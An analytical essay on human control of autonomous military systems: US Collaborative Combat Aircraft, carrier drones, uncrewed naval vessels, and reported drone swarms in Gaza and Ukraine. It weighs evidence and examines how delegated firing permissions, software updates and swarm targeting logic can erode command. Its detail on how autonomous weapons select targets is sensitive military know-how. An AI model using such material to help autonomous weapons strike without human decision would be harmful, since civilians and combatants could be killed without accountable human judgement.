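The U.S. Air Force's rule is that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." A human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times, and only that operator decides whether to release a weapon, according to the service's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

That announcement followed the first missile shot by a US CCA, in July 2026. Anduril told Trevithick that a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and Lattice received a *track*, meaning a target's position and movement. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. A YFQ-42A fired one in November.

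Both aircraft fired at digital targets rather than real aircraft. The July missile was also inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The tests therefore show that the aircraft can launch a missile on command, but not that the track, aircraft and missile together would destroy an enemy.

In December 2025, Australia's air force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 missile from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, the Australian counterpart of a CCA, and successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. Earlier that month, a Turkish Kizilelma drone had also fired at a real target. Trevithick, who reports both tests, doesn't say who gave the order to fire in either one, so they are better evidence about the weapons than about how decisions are divided between people and aircraft.

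The US accounts also leave parts of that division open.

| Step | Who does it | What the official accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The pilot, in the F-22 tests | The full list of orders a pilot can give |
| Choosing the route and manoeuvres | The aircraft's software | How far it may depart from the order |
| Finding the target | In July, Lattice received a track | Which sensor supplied it and who identified the target |
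| Deciding to attack | A human operator | Whether that person must be the pilot in the nearby fighter |
| Running the firing sequence | The aircraft | Which limits the pilot can set, and when permission expires |
| Acting after the link fails | Unclear | Whether an earlier permission still counts |

The firing sequence is the hardest step to reconcile with the rule. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's largest weapons programmes, said in the same announcement that CCAs can execute the sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". If the pilot chooses one track and the aircraft only waits until the missile is within range, the pilot has clearly made the decision. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a time window, as in a kill box.

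The pilot would decide much less if the permission let a CCA attack any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 180 kilometres in that time, so the aircraft the CCA attacked might have been that far away when the pilot gave permission, and possibly on nobody's screen. The announcements don't show that the Air Force plans to give permission this broadly, but they don't rule it out, and an official could describe both arrangements as a human decision to release a weapon.

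Air combat will also create pressure for broader permission, because it leaves little time to review requests. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close the distance at 36 kilometres a minute. If they are 80 kilometres apart when the pilot receives a request to attack, they will pass each other in about two and a quarter minutes, and they will close 12 kilometres during a 20-second review. The pilot could have several requests to review at once while also flying an aircraft.

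### Is the flight lead still in command?

The pilot who leads a formation of fighters, called the flight lead, has authority over the other pilots during the mission but is not usually a commander in the dictionary's sense. The Air Force's "quarterback" would seem to do the same job with machines as wingmen.

A CCA may get its goals from more than one source, though. Planners load a mission and its limits before take-off, and the software supplier chooses default settings. During the flight, the flight lead gives orders, and an operator on the ground might too. The July shot was a strike beyond line of sight, and Anduril mentioned only "an operator".

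A flight lead's order can conflict with a CCA's rule about reserve fuel. Suppose the lead orders the aircraft to patrol for 30 minutes. It has fuel for 45 minutes, needs 20 to get home, and has a rule to keep five in reserve. That leaves only 20 minutes for the patrol, so the aircraft can't follow both the order and the rule.

Human wingmen have this problem too. Before a flight, pilots agree on a fuel level at which they must turn back, and a wingman who reaches it tells the lead. The lead can then shorten the patrol, find a tanker or send somebody else. A wingman who follows a standing fuel rule is still subordinate to the lead, so having several sources of goals doesn't by itself remove a CCA from the lead's authority.

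The lead's position depends on which source takes priority and whether the lead finds out about the conflict. If the CCA reports that it must leave in 20 minutes and the lead can tell it to stay, the lead decides. With nobody aboard, the lead could even let the aircraft run out of fuel because the patrol matters more than the jet. If the software weighs the jet against the patrol and leaves on its own, the lead has lost a decision about which losses to accept, which is one of the five tests of command.

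Conflicting orders from two people would be a more serious problem. If the flight lead tells a CCA to protect a tanker while a ground operator tells it to attack a radar, the software needs a rule for which order to follow. A rule that favoured the latest order would let either person undo the other's plan without knowing it. Armed forces normally avoid this by giving control of an aircraft to one person at a time and requiring an explicit handover.

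They would need a similar arrangement for losing the flight lead. In a human formation, the other pilots know in advance which of them will take over. If an enemy shoots down the F-22, its CCAs still have missiles and perhaps permission to use them. The Air Force can keep its promise that a human stays in control at all times only if another person takes over at once, or if the permission lapses until somebody does.

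A flight lead directing one CCA that follows these rules remains in charge in every sense that matters to the lead's superiors. This is less clear for a group like the one that flew on 26 October. An order to "stop those four aircraft" would leave the software to decide which CCA fires, how many missiles each target gets, and which jet goes in first to draw fire. A flight lead normally assigns targets to wingmen, so the order would hand the software a real part of the lead's job. The lead could take that part back by approving which CCA attacks which target, if there were time.

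### Changing every wingman overnight

Human pilots change their tactics slowly because an air force writes a new manual, instructors teach it, and squadrons practise it for months, often adapting it as they go. CCAs with the same software could all change tactics at once. According to UA.News, Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

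In a war, this could let an air force respond to a new enemy trick faster than it could retrain its human pilots. If an enemy found a way to fool the software, every CCA could have a correction by the next day, including those whose pilots had never encountered the trick.

Nightly updates would also mean flying software that had flown few missions. A fleet of 150 CCAs flying two sorties a day would take ten days to complete the 3,000 or so missions that testers need to show that dangerous failures are rarer than one in 1,000. With an update every night, each version would fly at most 300 sorties, and even if none had a dangerous failure, that would only support a rate below about one in 100. Simulation would have to supply the rest of the evidence. Some evidence from earlier flights would still apply after a small correction, but somebody would have to judge how much.

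An update can also change how the force ranks its goals. If engineers lowered the value that the software assigns to each CCA, aircraft across the fleet would start taking risks they had avoided the day before, and flight leads who gave the same orders would lose more of them. A general who wanted human pilots to take more risks would have to tell them so, and they could object or ask what had changed. With CCAs, the same instruction might look like a routine adjustment to one number in a long list.

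The engineer's change to the number is closer to new doctrine than to a command, since the engineer has no authority over the force and a superior presumably has to approve the release. Like doctrine, the change shapes thousands of decisions without ordering any of them. But people interpret doctrine before they apply it in a fight, while software carries out the change directly. Whoever approves the change should therefore have at least the authority needed to order the same change in human tactics, and flight leads should hear about it before they take off.

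The Air Force's payment scheme gives pilots some influence over the software. A supplier receives its full licence fee only if its product meets its users' needs, and the Air Force says that operators' feedback and combat performance will affect what it pays. Pilots can easily notice when a wingman leaves its patrol area or misreads an order, but they are less able to judge rare failures. They might also prefer software that attacks readily to software that often holds back, even when holding back is right. How their feedback shapes the software will depend partly on what the Air Force asks them to rate.

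Choosing a primary provider would also expose most CCAs to the same flaw. The Air Force could reduce this risk by licensing a second program from its pool of six suppliers and running it on part of the fleet. An enemy who learned to exploit one program would still have to learn to exploit the other. But flight leads would have to train with both and would need to know before each mission which one their wingmen were using.

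## Motherships and uncrewed vessels on long missions

A fighter pilot gives orders directly to a CCA and expects it to land within hours. People delegate more when the vehicle that receives an order passes tasks on to other vehicles, or when it works for weeks before anyone can give it a new order.

A *mothership* is a vehicle that carries other vehicles and releases them during a mission. It may be an aircraft, a boat or a lorry, as Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb. In a *multi-level swarm*, some members direct smaller groups, much as a company commander directs platoons. A mothership that only carries drones to a release point doesn't create a multi-level swarm.

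### One order, three handovers

Suppose the captain's headquarters has a large carrier drone with twelve small drones aboard, some with good cameras and some with warheads. An officer orders the carrier to stop the launchers from hitting the convoy.

| Level | What it receives | What it has to settle | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | "Stop the launchers from hitting the convoy" | Where to look, when to release drones, how many to keep | To six drones: destroy any launchers on the west slope within 15 minutes |
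| Sub-group controller | An area, a target class and a time limit | Which drones search and which attack | To drone 4: attack the object at this position |
| Drone 4 | A position and a picture | Whether the object is still there, and how to approach it | Nothing |

At the second handover, the carrier passes the task to the sub-group controller without any information about the convoy. If one launcher has fired all its rockets and is driving away from the road, the officer would probably ignore it and look for another. The sub-group controller treats both launchers alike because it lacks that information. If the convoy turns back, the cancellation has to reach drone 4 through the same levels, and any broken link will stop it.

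Armies deal with this by passing the purpose down with the task. A US Army order includes the intent of commanders one and two levels up. Engineers could similarly have the carrier give the small drones a condition, such as attacking only launchers within range of the convoy, but the drones would then need regular reports of the convoy's position.

Releasing the drones also commits the force. A small drone that can fly 20 kilometres at 20 metres a second can stay airborne for about 17 minutes, and most such drones cannot return to the carrier. Once the carrier releases six of them, they must find a target in that time or be lost. An officer who approves each attack may have had no say in the decision to release them.

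### Carrier drones in Ukraine

The boldest claims concern the GOGOL-M, a carrier drone from the Ukrainian company Strategy Force Solutions. A company representative told Janes (2025) that it could fly about 300 kilometres and release two first-person-view drones, which could then operate independently for another 10 to 20 kilometres. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, reported that the released drones had found and attacked targets autonomously, according to Militarnyi's *Attacking Enemy With FPV Drones*. Strategy Force Solutions says it cannot yet release footage, and Kyiv Post describes the strikes as unverified.

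Brave1's claim, even if accurate, is about the two small drones. It doesn't show whether the carrier chose when and where to release them or released them at a point somebody had marked on a map.

There is better evidence for a simpler arrangement. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Forces Use “Mother Drone” to Strike Russia’s Kursk Region* reports that the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces released footage of a carrier-launched drone striking a target in the region. The carrier had a stated range of 60 kilometres. It also relayed radio signals, which suggests that people were still flying the small drones.

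Russia's carriers also seem to depend on human pilots. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Russian forces have for over a year mounted pairs of small drones on Shahed and Gerbera drones and controlled them through mobile-network modems. He adds, in Pitsuriak's report *Flash*, that they do this only once every week or two because it rarely works well. But the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said in February 2026, in TASS's *Use of Gerbera drone carrier to ensure operations deep behind Ukrainian lines*, that nobody had yet used the Gerbera this way.

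Kuzyakin gives plausible reasons why carriers are rare, regardless of who is right about the Gerbera. A mistake in preparation can lead to the loss of the carrier and every drone aboard, and the carrier is slow and easy to detect on radar. Each small drone also needs separate control and video channels, which the carrier must relay. Letting the small drones find their own targets would remove much of that radio traffic, so the weakness of the link is a reason to delegate more to the drones.

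Ukraine is also turning boats into carriers for attack drones and interceptors. In July 2026 a deputy defence minister said front-line units were testing motherships, according to Adevărul's *Bărci, avioane, roboți*, which retells a Business Insider report.

### Jiu Tian

China's Jiu Tian is far larger, with a wingspan of 25 metres and a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes. It first flew on 11 December 2025 in Shaanxi province, according to its state-owned manufacturer, AVIC. Xinhua's *China's 'Jiutian' large drone takes first flight, aims for versatile civil roles* (2025) calls it a general-purpose drone. Kadidal reports in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight* that AVIC designed it to carry six tonnes of weapons or cargo, including swarms of small drones.

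The pictures of a mass release come from a concept video shown on Chinese state television in May 2025, in which several Jiu Tians release hundreds of drones that coordinate an attack on US aircraft carriers (The Aviationist, 2025). The Jiu Tian's first flight shows that it can take off and land, but is not evidence that it can release a swarm, much less that software aboard could divide a swarm into groups and give them tasks.

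### Does a mothership direct others that decide?

A carrier that releases its drones at a fixed point does not direct them, because a timer could do the same. A carrier that relays signals between a human pilot and a small drone does not direct the drone either, since the pilot makes the decisions. A carrier arguably begins to direct its drones when it decides from its own sensor data whether to release three or six, where to send them, and whether to call them back for another task.

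A sceptic could say that even this is a nested plan, in which the lower levels are parts of one machine rather than subordinates. The same engineers may have written the software for all three levels, and on this view a carrier that hands a search to a sub-group is like a program that calls one of its own subroutines.

That description is fair if the small drones only carry out the carrier's calculation. It fits less well when drone 4 can act on something the carrier has never detected, such as a launcher driving away or a family beside it. The carrier then sets a task without determining what drone 4 will do, and that is the criterion in the test. This is true even if the same people programmed both, just as a lieutenant and a sergeant with the same training are still two people.

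A mothership of that kind would pass the test, although its small drones couldn't question a bad order the way a sergeant can question an officer's. At most, a drone could report that a condition had failed, if somebody had programmed it to. The public evidence doesn't establish that the GOGOL-M's carrier makes such choices, so for now this judgement applies only to a design.

### What ships must settle alone

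Vessels raise the problem of time. Suppose a commander sends four uncrewed ships to listen for submarines across a strait for two weeks.

One of the four ships detects what may be a submarine and has to choose between following it and staying in line. The power a ship needs grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so a day at 15 knots burns as much fuel as about 3.4 days at 10. If the ship follows at 15 knots for a day, it will have to leave the patrol more than two days early, and the other three will have to spread out or accept a gap. The group is therefore deciding whether following one possible submarine now matters more than keeping full watch next week.

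An uncrewed vessel also has to avoid ordinary shipping. Under the international collision rules, when two powered ships are crossing, the ship with the other on its right must give way, and the second ship should hold its course and speed. If the first ship does nothing, the second may turn, and it must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone. The uncrewed vessel's software therefore has to judge whether a fishing boat's crew has noticed the vessel. Two ships six nautical miles apart and closing at a combined 30 knots would meet in 12 minutes.

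Some encounters have little to do with navigation. A foreign navy may seize the vessel, as an Iranian warship briefly did with two American ones in the Red Sea in 2022. People in the water may need help from a ship with no cabin. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said a Corsair drone boat had rescued two Apache helicopter pilots.

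Losing contact is especially dangerous for armed boats. Yaylali (2026), in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*, reports that a stray boat reached the Turkish coast in March 2026 with its warhead aboard. It was the fifth out-of-control naval drone found on Turkish shores since September 2025. Butun (2026), in *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming*, reports that in June the Ukrainian Navy blamed Russian jamming for another that ended up off Romania. A boat on a two-week mission needs to be able to make its warhead safe without a radio link and after much of the boat has failed.

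### Defiant

DARPA built the USX-1 Defiant to test whether a ship can stay at sea with nobody to repair it. It is 180 feet long and has no bunks, galley or passageways. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log named after the No Manning Required Ship programme, gives a design goal of up to a year at sea without human intervention. Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026) reports a figure of up to 90 days from Arc, the boat company supplying a new electrical system.

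The voyages in DARPA's log are much shorter. In September 2025 Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to California in five days, an average of about nine knots. It covered another 1,000 by the end of the month. Between those trips, a crewed ship practised refuelling Defiant, which had nobody aboard, by pumping water instead of fuel.

Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. In March 2026 DARPA was running final acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery software, and Naval Technology (2026) described those trials as still under way in June. Work on its power supply has continued since. Hyliion is to test four 200-kilowatt generators on the ship, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). Arc announced in November that its system would detect and recover from faults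 by itself.

Recovering from a fault can change the mission. If two of a ship's four generators fail, it has half its power left and may have to give up speed, sonar or radio. An engineer could have set the order in which these are cut years earlier, to protect the machinery. But if the ship keeps its speed and switches off its sonar, it is no longer doing its job for the commander of the four ships in the strait.

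### The US Navy's vessels and the 2025 accidents

In January 2026, Captain Garrett Miller said the Navy had gone from four small uncrewed boats to hundreds during 2025 (Fletcher, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026). Miller, who commands the group that brings such vessels into the fleet, also announced three new divisions for them. The Navy aims to have 36 medium-sized uncrewed vessels by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026).

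One medium vessel, the 42-metre Seahawk, sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt this autumn. Its maker, Leidos, says it can avoid other ships, steer around restricted areas and switch to another radio link if its main one fails. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it and that the Navy has not released its present configuration. Cao nevertheless invited an audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Seahawk had people on nearby warships to correct it, so its sister ship Sea Hunter gave a better test of working alone when it travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego, although that account also comes from Leidos.

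Neither case shows several uncrewed ships dividing up work among themselves. The Navy has been trying to achieve this with small boats, but two tests off California in 2025 went badly.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies, out of a harbour. The GARC suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), crews began the tow with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. The GARC reportedly received "an inadvertent command", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*.

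In July, a drone boat from BlackSea and one from its competitor Saronic collided during another test. One boat had stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its side at speed, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one unnamed source. If it is right, part of the trouble arose at the interface between mission autonomy and the software beneath it, where the Air Force also wants to mix suppliers on its CCAs.

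The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, and the Navy office that bought the boats came under review, according to Reuters. The boats stayed in service. By March 2026 GARCs had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol during the war with Iran, a US military spokesman said in a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). This shows that the boats were used in operations, but gives little indication of how often people had to step in.

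### Orders two weeks old

The four ships' orders depend on assumptions about the world. The commander might assume that the carrier will pass through the strait, that a certain country is neutral, and that a particular sonar signature means an enemy. Suppose there are ten such assumptions, and each independently has a 1% chance per day of becoming false. The chance that at least one becomes false is about 0.3% over the 45 minutes of the captain's mission in the valley, and about 76% over two weeks.

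A commander's intent lasts longer than the instructions written to serve it. If the carrier takes a southern route instead, the vessels still need to protect it, but watching the northern strait no longer does so. A human captain who heard about the change could work out that the ships should move. The vessels' software could do so only if somebody had given it the purpose in a usable form and it received news of the carrier's route.

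After two weeks without communication, the old instructions are weaker evidence of what the commander wants now, even if they are still lawful orders and the ships are following them perfectly. The group's discretion has grown without anyone giving it more, because the software is applying the orders to situations the commander never considered.

### The submarine captain

Submarines are the best precedent for delegating decisions during long missions, because navies already send them away for weeks with standing orders and little communication. A submarine captain decides whether to follow a contact, how to handle a failed pump and when to risk being detected, and the admiral is still considered to be in command.

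A submarine that has been silent for two weeks can still have current orders, because it can usually receive news and new orders broadcast by headquarters without transmitting. The four ships could also listen for broadcasts, which would be an easy way to keep their instructions current. But an enemy could jam the broadcasts, and headquarters could not be sure the ships had received them.

Like the lieutenant in the valley, a submarine captain is answerable for the result and knows what superiors care about beyond their written orders. Other officers aboard can also object. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. By one crew member's account, which others dispute, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked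 him out of it.

The captain in that story reportedly came close to a catastrophic mistake, so it is poor evidence for relying on isolated human judgement. It does show the value of disagreement. Four ships running the same software would probably misread a signal in the same way, and a vote among them would then confirm the error.

Designers could instead let different instructions expire after different lengths of time. The rule to avoid collisions should never lapse, and permission to listen for submarines could last the whole voyage. Permission to follow a submarine might last three days without word from headquarters, and permission to attack one only minutes. After two weeks without contact, the group would still be listening for submarines and avoiding fishing boats. A commander who needed the strait defended throughout would have to send a crewed ship as well.

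## Coordinated drone groups in Gaza and Ukraine

Most of the groups described so far have worked together only in simulations or on test ranges, but Israel, Ukraine and Russia have all reportedly used drone swarms in combat. Much of the public information about these swarms comes from the manufacturers, the soldiers who fly the drones, or enemy forces that recover the wreckage.

### What a report has to show

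If ten drones arrive over a trench together, the soldiers in it cannot tell whether the drones are coordinating with one another. A simpler explanation is that each drone has its own pilot and the pilots are talking to each other. Another is that planners gave every drone a route and a target before launch, much as the Royal Air Force numbered its Brimstone missiles.

A report of a swarm has to show that software changed a drone's behaviour after launch in response to what another drone did or detected. The clearest evidence would be a drone taking over a lost drone's target without a pilot's instruction. A group of three drones can meet this standard, even if a person approves the attack.

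Some experts define a drone swarm more strictly or more loosely. In an interview for *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026), Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, counts only software that coordinates several drones in a strike with no operator involved. In The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar counts even a light show, provided the drones communicate and coordinate. But some light shows are entirely pre-programmed, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, and the drones in those shows don't have to respond to one another.

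Video seldom settles how a group of drones was controlled, because it shows how the drones moved but not why. Wreckage is more useful, since it can show that a drone had no radio and so no pilot steering it by radio. The drones' message logs would be the best evidence, but no public account of the cases below cites any.

### Gaza, May 2021

During its 11-day conflict with Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Israel flew small groups of quadcopters over the southern Gaza Strip to find rocket launch sites. According to The Times of Israel, each drone watched its own patch of land, and when a rocket went up, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the site. The commander of the paratroop company, identified in the press only as Major "Mem", said his unit had flown more than 30 sorties. The defence company Elbit made the drones and helped the unit refine its methods during the fighting.

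In *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (Defense One, 2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, called this the first combat use of a "true drone swarm", meaning drones that communicate and make collective decisions about where to go and what to do. But he describes a more modest operation, in which a small number of drones seem to have coordinated their searches while mortars and ground-based missiles struck the targets.

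Neither account gives an example of one drone responding to another. Drones can watch separate patches of land without doing so, because somebody could have divided the map before take-off. A drone moving to cover the patch of another whose battery was low would have met the standard. The Economist, in the article carried by The Straits Times, also calls this a combat swarm but says it is unclear how the drones communicated.

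Later reports have added little. A Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, reprinted in To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, found that Israel's military did not appear to have talked about swarming since 2021. Some experts thought the silence suggested technical problems, and the military declined to comment. An Israeli account summarised by Daily Alert says the drones also assessed damage after strikes. It dates their first combat use to 6 May 2021, four days before the fighting began, so its details may be unreliable.

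Some retellings also overstate the drones' autonomy. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the drones "fully autonomous" and claims they attacked targets without human intervention. Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm decided whom to kill. According to the better accounts, people decided whether to attack, and the drones only helped them find targets.

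### Swarmer's scout and two bombers

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that links drones of different makes. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with one scout and two bombers. A common mission against a Russian trench goes like this:

1. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage when they find an enemy position.
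2. The scout maps a route for the bombers.
3. The bombers settle between themselves which of them will release its bombs, and when.

The third step meets the standard, if the account is accurate. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says the drones also adapt if one runs out of battery. The officer is a better witness than the company, but the Journal does not name him or report watching a mission. His account is still the strongest public evidence of a coordinated group in combat, because he is a user and describes a specific choice the drones make.

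The officer said these missions need three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. Other units had used up to eight drones at a time, and Swarmer had tested 25. The number of pairs that might exchange data grows much faster than the number of drones, from 3 pairs among three drones to 28 among eight and 300 among 25. The officer said that at one stage even the drones in the small groups swapped so much information that they overloaded the network.

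Accounts differ on when a person approves the attack. In the officer's account, a person gives the command to engage before the drones have found anything. The Economist describes an operator who uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then engage automatically. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe an operator who sees what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision. They write that they develop such systems, and their main example is Swarmer.

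These arrangements could all fit Swarmer's statement that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. A person who gives approval in advance authorizes an attack on whatever the drones take for an enemy position in that zone, much as in a kill box, whereas a person who confirms later authorizes an attack on a particular trench. In both cases, the drones choose between the two bombers.

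Swarmer's totals are much larger than the officer's. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations, and by early 2026 Swarmer was claiming more than 100,000 combat missions. These totals count missions that used the software, and neither source reports how many involved several drones, let alone drones that responded to each other.

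### Pasika and one pilot for several drones

Sine Engineering, in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika, or "apiary". Hambling (2025) reports in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* that the operator marks zones on a map and the drones fly there without getting in each other's way. The operator then switches between the drones' cameras and picks the targets. A guidance system from another company can steer a drone through the final approach. Pasika's founders say that it is not an autonomous swarm or an AI controller.

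The Economist adds that the drones communicate by radio while they circle and wait, but the published descriptions don't make clear whether they coordinate with each other. If one moves aside because another has reported its position, they are coordinating their movements, though not their attacks, but they aren't coordinating at all if the software only plans routes that don't cross.

An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call-sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast to stop with individual drones. Sine claims a three- to fivefold gain in "operational efficiency" but doesn't explain how it measured this. It also says hundreds of military units use its systems, though this may include units with only its radio and navigation modules. At the end of 2025, Pasika's users were still flying small numbers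 of drones.

Reports from late 2026 mostly describe arrangements of this kind. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five heavy drones to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Its targets can be more than 25 minutes' flight away, so piloting five bombers there and back would otherwise take over four hours of pilots' time. Software flies the route, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. This saves a lot of labour, but the bombers don't have to respond to one another.

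In November 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported similar software for cargo drones, according to UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*. The operator marks an area, the software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. UNN doesn't say how many drones the battalion used or whether anything else changed that month.

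More ambitious drone groups were still being planned or developed in April 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reports that companies were developing interceptor drones that would hunt in swarms. *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports Auterion's statement that thousands of drones planned for Ukraine would be able to run its Nemyx software, but this does not establish how units will use them.

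### The V2U and its coloured wings

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said in published findings that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets by itself, but the directorate did not address swarming, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The early claims that V2Us work together came from Serhii Beskrestnov, who has inspected drones recovered in Ukraine.

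In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He said colours on their wings helped them recognise each other. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays the same post but mentions coloured markings on only one of the seven.

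CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* treats what appears to be the same incident as a group decision, saying that the drones left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians. Witnesses could have seen the drones circle and dive, but they could not have seen what mission had been planned.

People may also have directed that attack. According to CSIS, V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could fly the drone. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The best evidence that nobody controlled a V2U in flight therefore dates from the autumn, months after the best-known report, from the spring, of a group acting together.

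Without the modem, the later drones also lack the most obvious way to exchange messages, so any coordination among them is probably visual. CSIS says six or seven of them can fly in formation, scatter when air defences hit one, and regroup. It thinks the wing markings may serve as visual identifiers but calls this an inference it cannot confirm.

The Economist is more definite, describing a queue in which a red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it will follow.

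Suppose seven drones have targets A to G, in order of importance, and smoke hides drone 2 from drone 3. Drone 3's software treats drone 2 as lost, so drone 3 and each drone behind it move up one place.

| Drone | Original target | Target after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | E | D |
| 6 | F | E |
| 7 | G | F |

One blocked view has changed the targets of five drones, so that two now attack B and none attacks G. Drones 4 to 7 are working correctly. Each follows the drone in front, and the same moves would have been right if air defences really had shot down drone 2.

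In the version without a modem, people choose where to launch the drones, which map images to load and what to train the recognition software to find. After launch, nobody can approve a target, correct the queue or call the drones back. The designers' intended targets are also unclear. Long War Journal suggests that the software may fail to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its makers may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them.

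A more conventional Russian project seems not to have reached combat. The company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including one in which a large drone would direct up to ten small ones. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded these swarms, and the Ukrainian military personnel it spoke to could not confirm their use. Russia often tests unfinished systems in combat, so the swarms' absence is fairly good evidence that they are not ready.

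### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian quadcopters took off from lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* gives more conservative counts of a dozen or more bombers destroyed.

Operators flew the drones remotely. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the number of operators corresponded to the number of drones, which implies roughly one pilot per drone. If the signal lagged or failed, onboard software trained on pictures of bombers could finish the attack by aiming at a weak point. People had chosen the bases and the type of target beforehand.

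Spiderweb was a mass attack with some autonomy and no demonstrated coordination between drones. RUSI calls it "swarm-like", and Scientific American suggests that the onboard software made it more than a mass launch. The software did make each drone harder to jam, but a drone can recognise a bomber without responding to other drones, and neither account describes one drone taking over another's target. The attack was also more destructive than any reported attack by a coordinated group, so heavy damage is not evidence that drones were coordinated.

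Large numbers of drones in an attack don't show that they are operating as a swarm. In March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Economist wrote that swarms "may have played a role", but several hundred pilots or a well-timed plan could have produced the same scene. Even coordinating arrival times is hard. Pavlenko says Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones together, but after 200 kilometres they no longer arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react.

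### Have swarms changed the fighting?

Fink and Westlake write that these capabilities are "already reshaping warfare". Analysts told the Journal in 2025 that Ukraine's use of Swarmer was the first known routine use of swarms in combat. However, RUSI said in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Pavlenko said in July that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet".

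Some of this disagreement is about words. Pavlenko's definition excludes a group whose operator takes part in the strike, so he could be right even if the officer's account of Swarmer is accurate. RUSI prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for today's technology. That term suits Pasika and the Lasar's Group bombers, because one pilot can now handle several drones in both cases.

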